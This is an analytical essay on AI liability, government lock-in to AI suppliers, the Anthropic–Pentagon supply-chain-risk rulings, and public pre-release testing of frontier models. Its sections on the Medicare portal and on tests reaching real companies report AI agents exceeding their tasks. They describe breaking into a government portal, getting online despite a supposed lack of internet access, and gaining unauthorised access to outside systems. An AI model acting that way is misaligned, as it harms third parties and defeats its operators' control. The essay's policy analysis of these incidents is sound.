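Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed conditional protection from liability in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Governments would authorise private bodies to check that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers would choose whether to join, and those that passed would be protected from tort claims (private suits for harm) over customers' misuse of their models. They could still face claims under civil rights and consumer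 protection law. Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

Ball would certify the company instead of each model, because developers adjust their models almost weekly and a threshold written for one training method can miss models trained with the next. In the pensions department's case, a check of how the developer tests its updates might have caught the fault, while a certificate for the original version would not have covered the retrained model.

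The earlier example shows why conditional protection might work. Suppose now that customers' misuse would cause the $20 billion of damage. Under ordinary liability, a developer would pay for the tests only if it had at least $15 billion at stake. Under Ball's scheme, a developer that skips the tests faces a 2% chance of losing everything it has, and one that passes them faces no claim. A developer would therefore pay for the tests once it had $7.5 billion at stake, so those with between $7.5 billion and $15 billion would test only under Ball's scheme. But a 1% chance of the damage remains after testing. The victims could then claim nothing from the developer, and the customer who caused the damage, perhaps a fraudster, would be unlikely to have $20 billion.

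Advocates of strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm from its model even if it took reasonable care, base their objection mainly on that last point. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Some disasters would be too large for anyone to pay for, so he would let courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that revealed the same danger, while the developer could still pay. A jury would then have to put a price on a catastrophe that did not happen, and two juries could easily reach figures a hundred times apart.

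Both sides are partly guessing how courts would apply present law to AI. Courts have often declined to hold a manufacturer responsible for what a criminal did with its product. If they treated AI developers the same way, Ball's protection would be worth little and few developers would bother to earn it. If they held developers liable, the protection would be worth a great deal, and victims would lose as much as developers gained. Competition between certifying bodies is also a worry, because a body that depends on developers for its income may be tempted to go easy on them. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. Even Fathom, a non-profit where he was a fellow, doesn't rely entirely on private bodies. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, argues that private governance can't replace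 what only governments can do.

The European Union's approach is closer to Weil's. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of data from a defective product need not prove negligence, and the maker is liable for updates that it controls. The retrained pensions model would count as such an update. But a claimant who lost only money could not recover it under the directive.

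If nobody could pay for a disaster afterwards, outsiders can instead ask a court to prevent it. On 12 November a group of non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of frontier models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit will be hard to win because American courts rarely stop a lawful business over harm that hasn't happened yet.

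### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI controlled the agent, its task and its internet connection. The agent was not working for Services Australia, which runs the portal, so no known contract between OpenAI and Services Australia covers the loss.

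OpenAI looks like the party that could most easily have prevented the breach. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said developers can simply disconnect the computer, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). An agent that researches spending needs some access, but it hardly needs the freedom to attack what it finds. The government also had some control, and it later ordered an urgent security review of departments' outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

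Both sides also failed to act quickly. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, and then used an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The delay would have mattered a great deal if the agent had taken patients' records.

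Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine possible criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that AI agents are "a poor fit for offences of this kind", because prosecutors must prove what a person or company knew or intended, and the agent did something its operator had not directed. OpenAI will face no criminal penalty, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal controls, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. There is no public sign that the company has paid anything.

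Australia may close the gap over intent. On 10 November its government accepted 18 recommendations, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm and which "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would have to examine the company's precautions but would not have to prove the agent's state of mind. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations impose no new duty yet, and the government plans to legislate next year. Walsh doubts that fines can be large enough to matter to such rich companies and wants their leaders to be criminally liable.

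Ordinary compensation would have achieved even less, because the agent apparently took no personal details and the measurable damage was small. Weil's punitive damages are meant for cases like this one, where a small loss is a serious warning.

### Tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's models broke into part of Hugging Face during a security test in July. For that test, OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that its public products use, according to ImmuniWeb's *OpenAI breach puts every AI agent deployer on notice*. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that the models were supposed to have no internet access, but found a way online and concluded that Hugging Face would have the solution to their test. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Its *An alignment assessment of recent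 cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

In all these cases, the outside companies had agreed to nothing, and the testers controlled the network, the instructions and the safeguards. Under Calabresi's rule, the testers should pay. In a comment that Scimex (2026) published after the Hugging Face incident, one expert warned that institutions must not escape responsibility by saying "The AI went rogue". Similarly, since January 2026, defendants in California that developed or used an AI system can't plead that it acted autonomously. A victim must still prove fault and loss, and none of the outside companies appears to have sued.

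Liability changes when a government runs the test. UK government testers reported a separate case involving one of Anthropic's models. A public institute that sets up the exercise controls the network and the instructions, while the developer controls what the model learned and knows more about how it might behave. British law lets people sue the state for negligence much as they would a company, so an outsider who was harmed could at least claim against the state. How the institute and the developer would then divide the cost depends on their testing agreements, whose liability terms are not public.

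Liability is even harder to assign when anyone can download the model. Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping* notes that the Hugging Face disclosure came in the same week as an open letter from technology companies defending such models. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, the developer can't switch the model off or monitor its use. Holding the developer liable for every later use could end open publication, but if only the user were liable, they would often be unable to pay for the harm.

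### The school in Minab

Responsibility for the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children, is still disputed. The military chose the target and ordered the strike. Palantir's Maven system included Claude at the time. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reports that Amodei was unsure what role the model had played and said that a human makes the final decision. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press accounts in which officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

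The public terms don't settle who pays. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have applied if a person approved the strike, and its agreement with Palantir, which may assign liability for third-party claims, is not public.

The closest precedent is discouraging for victims' families. In 1988 the US Navy shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and the companies that built the ship's Aegis air defence system. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in 1992. The law bars suits over combat, and the court would not let the relatives avoid that bar by suing the manufacturers. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends to contractors, but a software supplier would certainly invoke it.

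Iran also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and in a 1996 settlement Washington agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims. The manufacturers paid nothing. After Minab, the pressure on suppliers has been mainly political. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connects the company's new emphasis on protecting civilians with the challenge it faces in a divided Washington, where it is more concerned about winning its next contract than about being sued.

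## Whether either side can leave

If the customer could go elsewhere, a supplier has reason to worry about its next contract, and it behaves better than one that worries only about lawsuits. No court can check how hard a developer tries to keep its summaries accurate, but a department doesn't need a court if it could move to a rival next month. The developer's ability to leave protects it too, since it may refuse to renew if a ministry presses too hard.

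### What a customer will put up with

Suppose a rival offers the pensions department an equally good service for $1 million a year. Switching would cost $600,000 in retesting, retraining and running two systems side by side, and the department expects to need the service for three more years. Its current developer can then charge up to $1.2 million a year before switching saves money. The developer could also keep the price at $1 million and let the service lose $200,000 a year in value. This abuse is more likely because it doesn't show up on an invoice.

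Suppose the department spends $50,000 a year keeping a second model tested and ready, which reduces its switching cost to $150,000. The developer can then charge only $50,000 a year more than the rival would. The department is up to $100,000 a year better off, even if it never uses the second model.

Making it easy to leave also discourages investment. A developer won't hire security-cleared engineers for a ministry that may end the contract within months, unless the ministry pays for them in advance. The two sides therefore need an exit that is easy enough to deter abuse but hard enough that they still invest.

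### What ties a government to one model

A general chatbot is easy to replace, but a model becomes harder to replace once other systems depend on it, as the Maven targeting system depended on Claude. Engineers have to reconnect the databases and tools to the new model, then check that its errors are no worse than the old one's.

Security approval is the slowest step in replacing a developer. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months, and the government separately certified Claude's cloud security in June 2025. Cloud providers and the department also test each new model before anyone uses it for operations, according to the undisputed facts before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A rival that has not started this process can't replace an existing developer this quarter, whatever price it offers.

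Staff habits and data formats also affect how easily the department can leave. Caseworkers learn which instructions a model follows and which mistakes to look for, and much of that knowledge doesn't carry over to another model. The department can easily export the letters and summaries, which are ordinary text, but it usually can't move a version of the model adjusted on its data off the developer's servers.

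Developers also retire models on their own schedule. In April 2025, less than two months after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI gave software developers three months' notice that it would withdraw the model from its API. An agency whose security review takes six months cannot adapt in that time. Anthropic's government models avoid this problem because a delivered copy stays as it is and the Pentagon decides when to install a new one.

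The legal right to leave varies by country and type of agreement, but having that right doesn't make a replacement ready any sooner.

### How long the Pentagon took to leave Claude

On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The military reportedly kept using it to propose targets in Iran. According to the Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, officials would have used "government powers" to stop Anthropic from withdrawing Claude before they had a replacement.

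Civilian agencies left quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury removed it from its systems within a week. On 2 March the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", work that should come before a departure. Trump gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September.

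The department roughly met that deadline. An official told DefenseScoop in September that all Maven work had moved to other models, and the department expected to finish moving its other classified work by October. Replacement therefore took six to seven months, which may reflect the order's deadline more than the time the work required. An agency that was not fighting a war or under a president's order might take longer.

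The cost of the move does not appear to be public, but some of it fell on other companies. Trade associations told the court that their members might have to re-engineer products to keep their defence contracts, and one of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. It is also unclear whether the new models do Maven's work as well as Claude did.

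The department has become less dependent on Anthropic, but changing the model inside Maven did not reduce its dependence on Palantir, which runs the system. The government as a whole also still wanted Anthropic's best work. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials met Amodei to discuss Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Officials could do without Claude once they had an equivalent model, but there was evidently no equivalent to Mythos.

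It is unclear even whether the relationship formally ended. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. But government lawyers argued in the California case that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated. The department may have stopped working with Anthropic without using its legal right to terminate the contracts.

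### The developer's way out

Developers have weaker legal rights to leave than the government does. A company under a standard federal contract has no equivalent of the government's right to terminate for convenience, and under an other transaction agreement (OT) it has whatever exit rights it negotiated. A developer can leave a voluntary testing agreement with a public evaluator far more easily.

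In practice, a developer's ability to leave depends on who runs the model. Anthropic could not shut down the copies it had delivered, so it could leave only by declining to supply the next version. The government could technically have kept using the old version as it gradually became outdated. OpenAI hosts its models for the Pentagon and controls access to them, so it could cut off the service within hours.

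Officials also tried to stop Anthropic from leaving on its own terms. In the post that announced the designation, Hegseth said the company would keep serving the department for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period. Anthropic pointed out in court that the department was requiring the company to keep supplying Claude while forbidding other contractors to use it.

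The six months were reasonable in themselves, since any customer needs time to replace a critical system. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change, but with Anthropic's two limits in place. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use, might have let the government keep the model without those limits.

### The two designations

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers might plant malicious code in military systems. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power, but covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage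 or manipulate a product. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

Anthropic sued in California over the first designation. Challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so two courts considered nearly the same events.

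### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under section 3252, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Her main evidence was the justification written by Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company. He wrote that Anthropic had been using the talks for public relations and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the two limits had been in force for two years and nobody had called them a risk until the argument became public.

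Lin also held that the designation broke the statute. In her view, Congress meant the statute to cover covert sabotage, and a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, whose office deals with research and engineering, wrote this one while he was still negotiating the contract. Hegseth also had to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, and his letters named none. Lin further held that the Constitution entitled an American company to notice and a chance to respond before the penalty, because the government had shown no urgency.

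The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin blocked that order and Trump's ban on federal use of Anthropic's technology. But she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for agencies such as NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had taken only interim steps. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

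### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the court reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

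The majority found no retaliation. It held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because Anthropic supported regulating AI. It also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. The majority deferred to the president and the defence secretary on how to weigh the risks of a constrained model against those of an unconstrained one.

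Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she disagreed about whether Anthropic fell within the 2018 act's definition of a supply chain risk. At the May hearing, she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, 2026). Katsas and Rao had questioned there whether judges could second-guess Hegseth (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

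All three judges had refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the department's AI supply during a war. But they conceded that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", as the law firm Jones Walker pointed out.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
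|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Who decided | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September, 2–1 |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | To secure an essential contract term |
| Whether Anthropic had a fair hearing | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

### How far the rulings conflict

Part of the difference comes from the statutes, since a supplier that is not an adversary can still be "any person". The courts also considered different risks. Lin considered whether Anthropic might sabotage a model, and found that it could not access or change a copy it had delivered. Katsas gave weight to refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model, which need no further action by the company.

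The second danger is real, but it is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic, since any developer's model may refuse and the department can test for refusals. The majority has a stronger argument when it leaves elected officials to weigh such risks, but that argument supports the officials' choice of supplier more clearly than it supports the security label.

The rulings conflict directly on the department's motive. Lin's account fits the sequence of events better, particularly since, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote that a deal was "very close." A department that feared sabotage would probably not have been hurrying to sign a deal. The majority's account fits what the department had asked for since the autumn, long before the dispute was public. The department could have had both motives, in which case the result depends on how much retaliation a court will tolerate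 when officials also have a lawful reason.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government in Washington, agrees with Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review. But he argues that a company can't embed itself in military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations". This is a good argument against limits that a company adds after the customer has become dependent. Anthropic's limits, however, were already in its terms when the Pentagon built Claude into its work, and the department, not Anthropic, asked to change them.

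On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to rehear the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when Morse wrote on 20 November. Going into December, the section 4713 designation still kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, while Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's other business.

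### What the rulings do to a supplier's power to refuse

A supplier can afford to refuse a term if refusing costs less than accepting. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from selling to the Pentagon directly, $150 million from contractors that use its model in defence systems, and $800 million from the same contractors' unrelated work. Suppose also that it would give up as much as $200 million a year to keep its usage limits. It would keep them if it stood to lose only its direct sales, but not if it also stood to lose the contractors' defence work.

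| What the department may do after a refusal | Yearly loss | Does the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop buying | $100 million | Yes |
| Also bar contractors from using the model in defence systems | $250 million | No |
| Also bar contractors from all business with the developer | $1.05 billion | No |

Lin blocked the third response, which was Hegseth's original announcement, but not the first. The D.C. Circuit allowed the second. In this invented case, that is enough to make the developer give in. Anthropic told Lin's court that all the measures together would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. It held out anyway, but a smaller company with fewer commercial customers might not.

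The two rulings also have different implications for suppliers who speak publicly about disputes. Lin treated Anthropic's statements about its contract as protected speech on a matter of public concern. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of the law could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes. A cautious company will plan for the worse outcome, so the public may hear less about the next disagreement over surveillance.

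The government could lose from this too. If a supplier risks a designation by refusing, the safest time to refuse is before the first contract. Developers with limits they won't give up may stay out of defence work, leaving the department more dependent on those that remain. There is little sign of this so far. ChatGPT and Grok joined the Pentagon's portal in August, and Anthropic kept negotiating even after its designation.

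### A second supplier, or a copy that nobody can withdraw

Having several approved suppliers is the best protection for a government, and the Pentagon has adopted it. The department pays for a second round of security reviews, testing and integration whether or not it ever switches. For Maven, that might mean running a sample of each week's work through two models and comparing the results. A second supplier also helps the first one in a crisis, because officials have less reason to compel a company they can replace. In ordinary bargaining, having a second supplier mostly favours the government, and it makes any one developer's usage limits easier to avoid.

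Portability terms cost much less. In April 2025 the White House budget office told civilian agencies to guard against lock-in with contract terms on data and model portability, knowledge transfer and clear pricing. The guidance does not cover national security systems, so it would not have helped with Maven. An agency can insist on owning its instructions, records and tests, and can connect its tools through an open standard such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and its rivals have adopted. These measures won't make two models behave alike, but they do make it easier to switch. Portability favours the buyer, though a developer that expects to lose customers more easily may offer smaller initial discounts.

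A government can also run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, on its own servers. No developer can retire that copy, raise its price or forbid a use. The government has to pay for the hardware and staff, and gets no help if the model fails. These models usually trail the best closed ones, and many of the strongest come from China, which would trouble a defence ministry. An open-weight model therefore works better as a fallback than as the main system. If it could do the pensions department's work nearly as well as the hosted model, the hosted model's developer could not charge much more than the difference in quality was worth. But if the government used its own copy for surveillance or targeting, there would be no outside party left that might refuse.

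### Notice and continuity

A notice period is useful only if it is longer than the time needed to replace the model. The Pentagon's experience suggests at least six months for classified systems, while a few weeks may be enough for an office chatbot. During that period, the developer has to keep chips and engineers on an old version that few others want, and it will expect the customer to pay for them.

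Requiring the government to give notice before it leaves protects the developer, which may have hired people to serve one ministry, but it can also make it hard for the government to leave. The EU's Data Act therefore caps the notice that cloud customers must give at two months, and normally gives providers 30 days to complete the move.

Continuity terms require the supplier to keep working while the customer moves to a replacement. American service contracts have long included an option for the government to extend them for up to six months at existing rates, and many also require up to 90 days of help with the handover. An OT contains neither term unless the parties write it in. These terms favour the government, and they burden a developer most when it wants to leave because it objects to what the government is doing.

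A sensible clause would freeze the terms of use during the changeover. The government would keep its service for six months, the developer's limits would stay in force, and neither side could add uses or restrictions. In February, this would have given the Pentagon the time it needed and let Anthropic leave as it had offered to. The Pentagon would have had to accept two limits on things it said it had no plans to do.

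### Escrow and step-in rights

Under an escrow agreement, a third party holds a copy of a supplier's software and releases it to the customer if the supplier fails. For a frontier model, the developer would have to deposit the parameters and the software that runs them, and update the deposit with every new version. Storing the copy is cheap, but guarding it is expensive because a thief would gain the developer's most valuable asset. The customer would also need enough chips to run the model.

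Escrow is most useful in a bankruptcy. American law lets a customer keep using software it has licensed even if the bankrupt supplier abandons the contract, though nobody has to maintain it. This does little for an agency that only rents access to a hosted model, and an escrowed copy would fill the gap. Developers will resist terms that could release the model because of a dispute over its use, since officials could then provoke a dispute to obtain it. Allowing release only if the developer becomes insolvent, or retires the model without replacing it, would address most of that objection.

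Step-in rights go further by letting someone else take over the operation. Britain's contracts for privately financed hospitals and schools typically let the public authority step in temporarily if there was a serious risk to health or safety. The banks had their own right to replace a failing contractor, which benefited them most. The state can also take over completely, as it did in different circumstances with Metronet. When National Express gave up the rail franchise between London and Edinburgh in 2009, a government company took over, and the same staff kept running the same trains.

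A government could similarly take over a secure installation that serves one ministry, provided the cleared engineers agreed to stay. It could hardly take over a commercial data centre that also handles requests from millions of other customers. Even for the secure installation, it would need a standby team that knew the system, and the developer would charge more to cover the risk of losing control. The new operator could keep the current model running but probably could not train its successor.

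The pensions department needs few of these protections. With a tested second model, its own records and six months' notice before a model is retired, it could leave at a bearable cost. A defence ministry needs most of them, and its suppliers need protection too. Suppliers can negotiate a fair handover, but while the section 4713 ruling stands, a contract can't stop the ministry from designating them a security risk when they leave.

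## Whether public evaluators can judge the developers they depend on

A department can leave a bad supplier in good time only if it finds out about the problem. The pensions department can count the medical details missing from its summaries, but it would struggle to find a hidden flaw without more access to the model than customers get. Governments set up evaluation institutes partly to look for such flaws for everyone who uses a model. The British and American institutes have more access than customers, but only because developers agree to give it.

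### What each side gives

Before releasing a new model, a developer gives the institute access for a few days or weeks, some of its engineers' time and sometimes internal data. American developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. A tester with only the public version might learn how often it refuses to write malicious code, but not how good the code would be if someone bypassed the refusals.

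The institute offers expertise that a developer can't easily hire. For example, few company employees have the clearance to judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons reveals a secret. It also lends credibility, since customers and legislators have more reason to believe a public body than a company reporting on its own product. In late 2024 the two institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published joint results.

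The institute is still the weaker side. It hires specialists and builds secure systems to test the models of a handful of companies, any of which can stop cooperating. This exposes it to hold-up. To protect its access, it may choose easier tests or write gentler reports, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

Suppose a test is worth $5 million to a developer, because it catches flaws early and reassures customers, and takes $1 million of staff time. A very critical report would cost the developer $10 million in lost sales. A developer that thinks such a report has a one in five chance gains $2 million on average by taking part. A developer that puts the chance at one half loses $1 million on average, so it stays away. The institute then tests the models that least need it, unless it softens its reports enough to attract the second developer.

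The second developer would also take part if the institute announced every major release it had not tested and customers' doubts about an untested model cost its developer $3 million. These numbers are invented, but developers have been reluctant in practice. Politico reported in April 2024 that several large developers had still not given the British institute early access, almost six months after companies agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit.

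### Who controls a test

The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in February and July 2025, and with Google DeepMind that December. They are public but not legally binding. OpenAI's includes a programme for sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute, alongside plans for AI in public services and investment in data centres. None of the three entitles the institute to a particular model by a particular date. The institute doesn't certify models as safe, and developers decide whether to release them.

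The American centre, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, also relies on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 its parent agency, NIST, announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to match the Trump administration's AI plan. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The full texts of the agreements don't appear to be public.

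President Trump added a second route on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government and the developer select together. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also gives nobody a right to sue, so a developer could not rely on it in court if officials kept a model longer or leaked what they had seen.

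The 30-day period was a compromise. A draft in May would have allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A tester with two weeks can run existing tests, but three months also leaves time to design new ones for anything that looks strange.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House finished the detailed framework in early August but planned to show it only to participating companies. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials must store the models securely and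 log who uses them, and several offices share the review. At the briefings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers would then examine nearly the same product that customers will get, but a developer that learns of a deep flaw at that stage can do little except delay the release.

Federal agencies soon faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since a public benchmark would help developers train for the test and show attackers what to aim for. But those reasons don't justify hiding who may see a model, for how long, and what happens if a developer objects.

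| Arrangement | Scope and timing | Publication | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Agreed with the developer, which chooses when to hand over the model | The institute, within limits agreed with the developer | The developer |
| American centre's agreements | Agreed with the developer | The government, which has stopped publishing the centre's reports | The developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA director decides which models count, and the developer whether to take part | Officials, who share classified assessments "as appropriate" | Formally the developer |
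| METR at Anthropic | METR has access much like an employee's | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Agreed with each assessor | The assessor, subject to redactions and requests for delay | OpenAI |

### How voluntary the American tests are

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, and the government allowed a partial return two weeks later, according to DW. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. This was the first such request by the US government before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and the administration cleared a wide launch in July.

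*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the order is voluntary "in name only", since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group much friendlier to the administration's technology policy, had reached the same conclusion in June. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that a compulsory permit system would need statutory authority that the order does not invoke. That is correct, but the Commerce Department didn't need the order because it already had power over exports.

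An American developer that refuses a test has to consider what the Commerce Department might do next, which gives the US government far more leverage than the British institute has. But that leverage belongs to the officials who control exports, not the people who run the tests. A developer might hand over a model mainly to keep those officials happy, and a bad test result might not affect whether they allow its sale.

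The secrecy makes this worse. In a Center for American Progress analysis, Adam Conner describes a hypothetical case in which officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one. Nothing suggests this has happened, but outsiders could not check, because nobody has published criteria for choosing partners.

### Pressure from governments

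Britain's institute has a budget about eight times the American centre's $10 million a year, yet it lost early access because of a decision in Washington. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release. It reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The Financial Times separately reported that Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1 before launch, though comparable American organisations had it. The newspaper called this a first for a major model, though Politico reported that several developers had been slow to give the institute early access in its first months. British officials feared that American companies were going along with the administration, but Anthropic had given no explanation,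 according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The American request would be an obvious explanation, but nobody has confirmed the connection.

The European Union had a similar experience. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the export controls ended that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain and the EU could not have prevented these losses by drafting their agreements better, because the US government was not a party to them. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner asks whether the unpublished framework itself stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

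The most visible damage to public evaluation so far has come from governments. Neither episode looks like a developer punishing an institute for a critical report, though developers may do that quietly.

The American centre's difficulties also began inside government. Officials hired a director in April and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency has been acting director since. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and members of Congress were asking why. OpenAI, whose models the centre tested, was urging policymakers to give it more money and support. The Associated Press reported all this in November in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), along with a recent White House request that the centre's officials report to it informally. The AP's sources were two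 former officials who spoke anonymously.

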